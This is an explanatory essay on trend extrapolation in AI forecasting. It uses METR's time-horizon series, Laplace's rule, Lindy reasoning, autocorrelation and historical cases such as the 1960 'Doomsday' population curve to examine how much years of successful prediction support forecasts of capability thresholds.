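# Trend extrapolation: what years of successful prediction show about whether a threshold will be reached

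## What a trend forecast claims

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a line or curve to years of measurements and extending it past the last one. Demographers and engineers have long used this method. It has also become a common way to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a given level of ability, because several measures of that ability have risen very regularly. Extrapolation is more uncertain than interpolation, which estimates values between known measurements, because there are no later measurements to constrain the curve.

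A trend forecast has five parts. The first is a series of measurements of one quantity, taken in the same way at several dates. The second is a fitted curve, which summarises the trend, or regular change in the series, in two or three numbers. The forecaster then extends the curve beyond the data, and this step is the extrapolation. The fourth part is a threshold, a level above the data at which people expect something important to happen in the world. The last is the forecast's result, the date at which the extended curve crosses the threshold. Readers often see only this date, but it depends on the choice of quantity, curve shape and threshold.

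A much-discussed forecast of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the software tasks that leading models from 2019 to 2025 could complete. They fitted an exponential curve to the results and extended it to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was that models would reach this threshold in mid-2029.

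### Measuring the 50% time horizon

METR's series tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The researchers collected 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips. Professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that suits quantities that differ by factors rather than by amounts. The researchers had no such timings for 21 tasks,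 so they estimated those lengths themselves.

The models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, inside software that let them run commands and use tools. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues described this decline with one curve per model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

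Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*. The fitted parameter β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h*, also fitted, is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, because when *t* = *h* the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. The 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve reaches 80%, was four to six times shorter. The curve's S shape describes how one model's success varies with task length and has no bearing on whether progress over the years will level off.

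METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current measurements, lists several common misreadings of the term "time horizon". The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours; models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

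The series plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single point. If the collection contains many tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be overestimated, which raises the whole line without changing its slope much.

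### Linear on which scale?

People often call such a trend linear, which is roughly true only if the vertical axis is logarithmic. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. At one millimetre to the minute, o3's horizon would be eleven centimetres above zero and GPT-2's a thirtieth of a millimetre, so the early models would almost vanish and the curve would shoot up at the end. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two, and the same data lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, which is multiplication by the same factor in each period. The time that a doubling takes is called the doubling time.

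Other measures rise in a straight line on an ordinary axis. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The index has no natural unit, and the best score has risen by roughly the same number of points each year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam's critique of such charts, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of ten points corresponds to tasks four times as long, and a steady gain in points corresponds to exponential growth in task length. "Linear" progress on the ECI and "exponential" progress on METR's chart, with its doubling every seven months, may therefore be the same progress measured in different units.

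METR's scale uses the logarithm of human time, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds the same amount of difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. They found that extra length adds hardly any difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally tall on the chart. METR's scale holds up fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range, but models that crossed that range quickly could have produced a steep section of the trend line that is a poor guide to the pace afterwards.

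### The year-by-year argument

By late 2026, METR's chart covered more than seven years of models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America says that some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

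A record like this encourages a short inference. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic of his who names METR's measure and the ECI among the metrics that have grown exponentially, and who concludes that "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines". (Timelines are the field's word for the time left until some very capable kind of AI arrives.) Written out in full, the year-by-year argument goes like this:

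- Premise: the trend has held in every year so far.
- Premise: a trend that has held in every year so far will hold next year.
- Premise: once next year has passed, the same reasoning will apply to the year after it, and so on.
- Conclusion: the trend will hold until it reaches the threshold.

Extending a trend by many years is harder to justify than extending it by one. In 2027, the same reasoning can be used to forecast 2028, but only if the 2027 reading falls on the trend line. Someone forecasting in 2026 does not have that reading and cannot assume it. If there is even a small chance each year that the trend will break, the chance of a break before the threshold grows with the number of years needed to reach it.

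The conclusion of a trend forecast and how people use it involve three claims: that the trend will hold next year, that it will hold every year until the threshold date, and that reaching the threshold will have the expected effect. Past success is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others, as METR's forecast illustrates.

With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for next year is that the longest horizon will grow by a factor of about 3.4. Each year's results test a forecast of this kind. After several years there is a record of successes and misses, and it is reasonable to rely on it.

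The claim about the threshold date is much larger. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings, which would take about three years and eight months at the same pace. (The fitted line reaches the threshold a little later because o3 lies above it.) Suppose one trend will break in 2028 and another will last until 2035. Both produce the same readings through 2027, so good readings up to then do very little to distinguish them. The claim that the trend will last until the threshold date can be fully tested only when that date arrives.

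No model in the paper's series had come near a one-month horizon, so the series includes no observations of what such a model does. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that a system better than most experts who have a month to work would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They added that new employees begin to be useful after about a month. These arguments are about work and organisations, and the steadiness of the trend is not evidence for or against them. Naam contends that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than the chart would lead one to expect. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to the gap between their tasks and real work, but their calculated range of dates, about two years wide, includes neither.

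Even people who reject long extrapolation accept the short kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that extending a long-steady line by another year or two often works reasonably well, though lines sometimes change. They object that nobody knows which height on the graph corresponds to which ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, also find that some inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power, provide real predictive signal for near-term action. They add that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its methods.

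### Hume, Russell's chicken and the opposite error

In 1739, David Hume pointed out that no demonstration can prove that cases we have not observed will resemble those we have. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that induction will work since it has worked so far already relies on induction. Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Hume's argument applies to anyone who extrapolates a trend, but it applies equally to the belief that bread will nourish us tomorrow and to the sceptic's belief that trends will go on ending because they always have. Since it counts equally against every forecast, it gives no reason to prefer one to another, even though some forecasts are plainly better than others.

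The year-by-year argument is flawed because it uses a record of one-year successes to support a claim about many years. One can measure how serious this flaw is from how far beyond the data the threshold lies and how often extensions of that length have come true. Russell's chicken was fed every day until the farmer killed it. If it lived a hundred days, the rule "there will be food tomorrow" failed only once, but those hundred mornings gave almost no evidence of how long the feeding would go on. The farmer's reasons for feeding the chicken would have been better evidence than another hundred mornings.

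The opposite error is to answer any extended line with "every exponential ends". This is true of anything that depends on finite resources, but without a date or a level it is not a forecast, because it fits both a trend that stops next year and one that stops decades after crossing every threshold of interest. The sceptic can't simply read the missing date off the chart, either. METR does not fit a levelling-off curve to its horizons, on the grounds that they show no slowing so far and that small differences in early data can lead to wildly different ceilings. A sceptic who wants to make a forecast has to name what will run out and roughly when, and then runs the same risk of being wrong as someone who extends the trend.

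A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope or shape, and it can be upward as well as downward. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, down from the earlier estimate of 207. METR later investigated the AI company Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If these changes last, the old trends did end, but growth sped up, and anyone who expected the thresholds later because "every exponential ends" was wrong about the direction. The changes also complicate the premise that the trend has held every year. Growth in the time horizon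 has stayed roughly exponential since 2019, but its rate has changed, and the date of a crossing depends on the rate.

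## What a run of successful years proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how far a record like METR's, with about seven good years since 2019, should move anyone's opinion. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. For hypotheses *A* and *B* and data *D*,

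$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds of *A* against *B* after seeing the data. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If a wet pavement is four times as probable after rain as after a dry night, seeing one multiplies the odds of rain by four. If street cleaners hose the pavement down every morning, it will be wet whether or not it rained, so the ratio is one and the wet pavement is no evidence of rain.

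### Seven good years and a break in 2028

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster gives a 40% probability to the trend lasting past 2030, 30% to a break in 2027–2030, and 30% to a break in 2020–2026. The trend then holds through 2026. That rules out a break in 2020–2026 but leaves the ratio between the other two probabilities at 4 to 3. The chance that the trend lasts past 2030 rises to 0.40/0.70, or 57%, and the chance of a break in 2027–2030 rises to 43%.

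The odds of no break by 2030 against a break in 2027–2030 were 4 to 3 before the data and are still 4 to 3. Seven good years were certain on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one. The record did lower the chance of a break at some point up to 2030, from 60% to 43%, but only by ruling out the earlier breaks. The chance of a break in 2027–2030 rose from 30% to 43%, so on these numbers it is wrong to argue that seven good years have made a break in the next four years less likely.

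More frequent measurements, even monthly readings that all fell exactly on the line, would leave the odds at 4 to 3. The odds would change only if trends that are about to break looked different beforehand, for example by slowing for a year or two as a logistic curve does, and if the data were good enough to show the difference.

### When the yearly chance of a break is unknown

The strongest objection to this example is that it assumes the odds between break dates. Real forecasters do not know how fragile a trend is, and a long run of successful years is evidence that it is sturdy. A trend with a 5% chance of breaking each year has a 70% chance of lasting seven years (0.95⁷), while one with a 30% chance of breaking each year has an 8% chance (0.70⁷). Seven successful years therefore favour the sturdier trend by a likelihood ratio of about 8.5, which is substantial.

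Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the general case in the early nineteenth century. As Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, recounts, Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats this *n* times, getting white every time. How likely is black on the next draw? Let a white ball stand for a year in which the trend holds, and let *p* be the unknown chance of a white ball. Laplace assumed that before the first draw every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* good years in a row is then the average of *pⁿ* over all those values:

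$$\int_0^1 p^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same integral, the probability of *n* + *m* good years in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the probability of the *n* years already seen gives the chance of *m* more:

$$P(m \text{ more good years} \mid n \text{ so far}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Seven successful years support a forecast, but they support it less the further ahead it looks. After seven such years, the chance of one more is 8/9, or 89%. The chance of seven more is 8/15, or 53%, and the chance of twenty more is 29%.

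If the yearly chance of success stayed at 89%, the chance of seven more good years would be only 44%. Laplace's rule gives 53% because each further good year would raise confidence in the next, so the yearly chances run 8/9, 9/10, 10/11 and so on up to 14/15. The year-by-year argument is sound on this point, but each year still carries some chance of failure, and the chance of at least one failure by 2033 is almost half.

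Laplace's rule is consistent with the example with the 4-to-3 odds. Someone who applied his assumption at the start of 2020 would have given a probability of 1/12 to the trend lasting past 2030, 1/24 to a break in 2027–2030, and 7/8 to an earlier break. The odds of lasting against breaking in 2027–2030 were therefore 2 to 1, and they are still 2 to 1 after seven good years, which again rule out only the early breaks. Saying that the trend has proved sturdy describes the same revision as saying that the early breaks did not happen. The optimism about later years was already in the prior (the probabilities assigned before the data), because anyone who starts with Laplace's assumption believes that most trends that survive seven years will survive another four. A forecaster who starts at 4 to 3 believes this less strongly. Seven years of a single trend cannot show which of them is right about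 trends in general, though a record of many other trends could.

A run of successful years also does little to distinguish one low break rate from another. Seven years without a break are only 1.24 times as likely if the yearly chance of a break is 2% as they are if it is 5%. Yet the chance that the trend survives the next twenty years is 67% at the lower rate and 36% at the higher. Seven good years can show that a trend is not very fragile, which is nearly all that a one-year forecast needs, but they give little evidence about the difference between low rates that a twenty-year forecast depends on.

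Laplace's prior is also open to question. Before there are any data, his rule gives a 50% chance of failure in the first period. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that someone using the rule would have given a 50% chance to nuclear war in 1950, and the same chance to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, collapsing in its first year. The essay's remedy is to add a number *M* to the denominator, so that the chance of a break next year is 1/(*n* + *M* + 2), and to choose *M* so that the first-year figure is reasonable. If a 10% chance of a break in the first year seemed about right in 2019, *M* is 8. After seven good years, the chance of one more is then 94% instead of 89%, and the chance of seven more is 70% instead of 53%. The data are the same in both calculations, but the record is so short that the assumption made in 2019 carries as much weight as the seven years of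 data.

Laplace used 5,000 years of recorded sunrises to put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,251 to 1. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the rule he used suits only someone with no reason to favour one frequency over another, and people who know why the sun rises have such a reason.

### From Laplace to Lindy

A further difficulty is that nobody hands the forecaster a natural unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by letting the trials become arbitrarily short. The chance that a run of length *T* continues for a further time *t* is then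 simply

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

This formula underlies an argument that the blogger Scott Alexander made in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For anyone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which holds that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019 and estimates that the trend will last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

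Alexander explains the idea with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be an extraordinary coincidence to walk past in the last hour before its next eruption. A geyser that erupted ten minutes ago may well erupt again within the hour. The 22% follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that today is a random moment in the trend's duration, so that the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a seven-year-old trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

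The three ways of calculating give these chances that a trend with seven good years behind it will last a given number of further years:

| Further years | Laplace's rule, counting in years | Lindy formula | Laplace's rule with a 10% chance of a break in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| 2 | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 84% |
| 7 | 53% | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 44% | 41% | 62% |
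| 20 | 29% | 26% | 44% |

### How much the 22% depends on

Alexander says both that a process will "on average" last as long again and that this is the median prediction. Ord shows that these two claims require different distributions. In the Pareto distributions that Alexander uses, a process that has lasted *T* years has a chance of lasting *t* more equal to (*T*/(*T* + *t*)) raised to a power α. With α = 1, the median remaining life equals the present age, but the small chance of extremely long survival makes the average infinite. For the average to equal the present age, α has to be 2. A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. Ord also discusses a mechanism proposed by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls below a minimum. Under this mechanism, α is one half,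 and the chance that the trend ends within two years drops to 12%. Alexander admits that he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The starting date matters even more. Alexander notes that dating the era from 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, makes the era fourteen years old and gives a 12.5% chance that it will end within two more. But Alexander's rule uses the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's series appears to have become steeper around 2024. If that change is real, the present trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and it had a 50% chance of ending within two more. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends trying several plausible starting dates and averaging the answers, which gives 28% for 2012, 2019 and 2024.

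The assumption that today is a random moment comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who used it in 1993 to predict how long many different things would last. Ord reports that Gott tested it on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. But that range is very wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year trend, it means another nine weeks to 273 years.

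The physicist Carlton Caves objected to applying Gott's rule to everything. He found 24 dog owners in his department and picked six of their oldest dogs, all over ten. The rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Physics World reports that Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Caves (2008) concludes in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule should be used only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales. Kierland and Monton (2005) also find faults in Gott's reasoning in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, but they defend its central insight that in many circumstances a process that has lasted longer is likely to have a longer future.

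Ord's analysis shows how both can be right. If something has a constant but unknown yearly risk of ending, its survival is evidence that the risk is low, so its expected remaining life grows with age even though it has not become sturdier. This effect persists if the risk rises slowly, fades if the risk is known to exceed some minimum, and disappears if the risk rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. Even for people, estimating that everyone's remaining life equals their present age would be too high half the time and too low half the time, but the estimate would usually be badly wrong.

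An AI trend is more like the dogs than Alexander's default allows, because forecasters know something about how fast spending and electricity supply can grow. People also look at a trend when it has become striking or is nearing a threshold, not at random moments. Even a very long run doesn't make a trend much more likely to continue. In an earlier essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander remarks that world population followed one pattern of growth for tens of thousands of years, until around 1960.

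### Who bears the burden of proof

Alexander concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level. They should either model what drives AI progress and say where existing models go wrong, or explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default. It is fair to ask this of someone who offers only the slogan about sigmoids. A sceptic who is sure the trend will end before 2029 needs a reason, because with no information at all the chance of that is roughly one in four.

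But the same default can also count against people who doubt that a trend will reach a threshold. Under the Lindy formula, a seven-year trend has even odds of lasting another seven years, so the default favours the trend reaching a threshold closer than that and falling short of one further away. METR's central forecast for one-month tasks is mid-2029, less than three years off. A trend of this age has about a 70% chance of lasting three more years, which leaves nearly one chance in three that it breaks first. For a threshold twenty years off, the chance is 26%, and anyone confident of reaching it needs a model to justify that confidence.

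### Are seven years seven tests?

Laplace's draws from the urn are independent of one another, apart from what they reveal about the mixture, but successive AI models are closely related. Each one builds on its predecessors' methods, runs on the next generation of much the same chips, and is funded by the same few companies. If one model lands above the trend line, its successor probably will too.

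Statisticians measure this dependence with the autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between each reading's deviation and the next one's. Correlated readings carry less information than their number suggests, and the usual way to express the loss is the effective sample size. Stan's *Effective sample size*, from the manual of a widely used statistics program, defines it as the number of independent readings that would allow an equally precise estimate. According to R Documentation's *ESS*, the effective size is the number of readings divided by 1 + 2Σρₖ, where ρₖ is the correlation between readings *k* steps apart. If the correlation fades by the same factor at each step, so that ρₖ = ρᵏ, the sum equals ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

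$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, twenty readings carry about as much information about a mean as two independent ones by the long-series formula, or nearly three by an exact calculation. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about seven. The slope of a fitted line loses precision in a similar way, so the growth rate can be much less certain than it looks, even when dozens of points lie close to the line.

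Dependence also affects the count of successful years. If companies release twice as many models in a year, the chart gains points but the trend gets no older, and the Lindy formula uses only the trend's age. A second chart made from the same models, such as one of the Epoch Capabilities Index, adds little for the same reason. A year tests a trend only if something could have broken the trend that year. Suppose that by 2023 the leading companies had bought enough computing power to carry the trend through 2025. The trend would then almost certainly have continued through 2024 and 2025 whether it was sturdy or fragile, so the likelihood ratio for those years would be close to one. The informative year would be the one in which the companies next had to find money and chips.

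Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that about twenty effective data points are too few to reliably tell trend breaks from noise. He suspects that the apparent bend in 2024 is partly due to luck. He also suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the tasks companies train their models on, in which case progress would look slower on a more representative set of tasks. If nobody can be sure whether the trend broke in 2024, then the claim of "seven years without a break" is partly an interpretation of the data.

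### Measures chosen because they were smooth

People can chart AI progress in hundreds of ways, and the charts that become famous tend to be the tidy ones. Suppose there are 200 candidate measures, and each has a 5% chance of following a straight line for seven years by luck alone. About ten of them will do so, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Finding a straight chart after such a search is therefore no evidence of an underlying regularity. An identical chart would be evidence if someone had picked out that single measure in 2019. If a real regularity would keep the measure on a straight line with a probability of 80%, and luck would do so with a probability of 5%, then the result favours the regularity by 16 to 1.

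Yudkowsky has made a version of this complaint for years. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he says that even as the world ends, there may be smooth trend lines underneath that somebody could point to in hindsight. The comment was prompted by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose abilities had seemed sudden to many people. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, had observed that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The trend was real, but Barnett picked this measure from the many available after GPT-3 had already surprised people.

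The same worry partly applies to METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues published it in 2025 and measured the models of earlier years in retrospect, and the chart became famous partly because the trend over those years was so straight. Only the measurements made since publication are free of this selection, and they cover less than two of the seven years. However, Becker cites work by his colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, who estimated time horizons for several kinds of task and found that the levels differed greatly between domains but rose at strikingly similar rates. If most of the measures people try rise at a similar rate, it matters less which one became famous. But these measures were taken on the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent series.

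### Predictions that rivals share

In November 2021, Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy smoothly, with each system somewhat more useful than the one before. Yudkowsky expected business as usual, followed by a sudden jump with catastrophic results. He said they both knew the research on skilled forecasters, so they would both predict the near future by extending straight lines for as long as there were lines to extend. Christiano replied that it was plausible they agreed about the near term, but that if they did, Yudkowsky should not point to the world five years later and claim it looked the way he had said it would.

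Alexander sums up their positions by saying that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead". If both men extend the same line to 2026 and the data follow it, the likelihood ratio between their views is one, so the data don't favor either view.

Christiano claimed that his view of advanced AI rested on beliefs that also bear on ordinary near-term questions, and that if those beliefs were more accurate than Yudkowsky's, they should produce better forecasts on such questions. For example, he thought that Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and he proposed that they pick some trends and each give a probability of a break. He added that if Yudkowsky's view had no bearing on any near-term question, that was an important asymmetry between them.

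Many trends can supply in one year the evidence that a single trend would take many years to supply. Suppose one forecaster thinks that 3% of trends break each year and another thinks that 15% do. If ten unrelated trends all hold for a year, the likelihood ratio is 3.7 in favour of the forecaster who expected fewer breaks. That success also supports the same forecaster's long-term forecasts, because they depend on the same belief about how often trends break.

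Successful extrapolation in other fields supports a forecast about AI only to the extent that the forecast depends on the general belief that trends rarely break. Someone can consistently believe this and still expect AI progress to rise above its trend once AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Evidence about shipbuilding or solar panels would support the general belief without changing the case for this exception. Yudkowsky thought that forecasters who called every surprise smooth in hindsight could never be proved wrong. He complained that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had surprised those who expected gradual progress.

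### When a success counts

Early in 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put it below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also wrote down in advance how far each outcome should shift the odds between them. A gold medal would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky, since 16 is twice 8. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level, and commenters on the post report that a public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

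One forecaster had called this success twice as likely as the other had. Although the question was precise and both forecasts were made before anyone knew the answer, the success shifted the odds between their views by only a factor of two. Christiano thought even this might be too much, because neither man had studied the question closely. He also said in advance that the result would have little bearing on trend extrapolation, since olympiad mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate.

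The medal was hardly a surprise when it came. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that AI systems had been close to this level for months, and that in May 2025 Google had announced a solution to a medium-hard problem from another elite contest. Yudkowsky deserves credit because he gave his probability years earlier, when the outcome was in serious doubt. A forecaster who predicted the medal in June 2025 would have deserved almost no credit, because well-informed rivals would have predicted it too.

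A precise forecast that comes true is stronger evidence for the extrapolator than a vague one, because the sceptic is less likely to have expected the same result. Nearly everyone expected AI models to improve in 2026. If the extrapolator gives "models will improve" 99% and the sceptic gives it 95%, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and barely changes the odds. The extrapolator might give 60% to a forecast that the longest time horizon will land within a narrow band, and the sceptic 15%. A hit would then multiply the odds by four, but the extrapolator also runs a larger risk of missing. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which fits the loose claim that horizons grow exponentially but counts against anyone who had committed to 207 days.

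GPT-3 was arguably a success of the stronger kind, because the people who had bet on the trend lines were right where most others had expected them to be wrong. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Alexander quotes, argues that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the trends continued, which shocked almost everyone who had dismissed the strategy of simply building larger models. Gwern did not take this as a reason to trust trend lines in general, and wrote in the same comment that "Trends happen, until they stop".

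According to Becker, most people who now trust straight lines began as sceptics. They changed their minds through experience rather than debate, as the lines repeatedly predicted what AI would do next better than their own informal guesses did. This experience is some evidence for the lines because it compares them with an alternative, and it ought to make anyone hesitate before replacing a line with a hunch about next year. But the guesses were seldom written down and are easily misremembered, and the comparisons people could observe were mostly about the next model or two. A sceptic who wants a better test can write down today their own range for next year's reading, next to the line's range, and do the same for five years ahead.

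## How earlier trend forecasts turned out

Written forecasts with dates allow a fairer test than remembered guesses. An unusually exact one fell due on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in the *Science* paper *Doomsday*, had fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on that date.

### A curve that reaches infinity

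In the simplest model of a population, each person adds the same number of people per year on average, so the population grows exponentially and its doubling time never changes. Biologists often add a brake. Growth per head falls as the population gets more crowded, which produces a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that this suits fruit flies in milk bottles better than it suits people, who can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might develop better technology and live longer. They therefore let growth per head rise with the size of the population *N*:

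$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1+1/k}$$

Here *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from the data. The solution of this equation goes to infinity at a finite date. The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, and found the constants that fitted them best:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

In this formula, *t* is the year. They gave margins of ±5.5 years for the date and ±0.009 for the exponent, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

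Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, on which population is inversely proportional to the number of years left. When half the remaining time has passed, the population has doubled. At the start of 1960 there were 67 years left, so the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026, so the curve reaches infinity by then, whereas exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity in a finite time.

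### A conditional forecast and a joke

According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", so strictly it was a claim about what would follow if the trend continued. The exact day was a joke. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the forecast date was uncertain by five and a half years, so the exact day could not be predicted.

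According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster wanted to draw attention to the trouble that awaits any population whose growth keeps accelerating, and did not believe that the human population would become infinite. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) reports that Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, regards the absurd conclusion as deliberate showmanship and notes that von Foerster had once worked as a stage magician.

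Parts of the argument nevertheless seem to have been meant seriously. Von Foerster and colleagues observed that technology had kept pace with population for more than 100 generations, and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. This is the year-by-year argument applied to generations. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that they could predict it to within about ten years because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

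The extension was 4% of the time their data covered, but it was far longer when measured in population, which is what the curve forecasts. The fitted curve doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times between then and doomsday. The margin of 5.5 years doesn't account for this problem either, since it measures how precisely the data determine the date if the hyperbola is the right curve and stays right.

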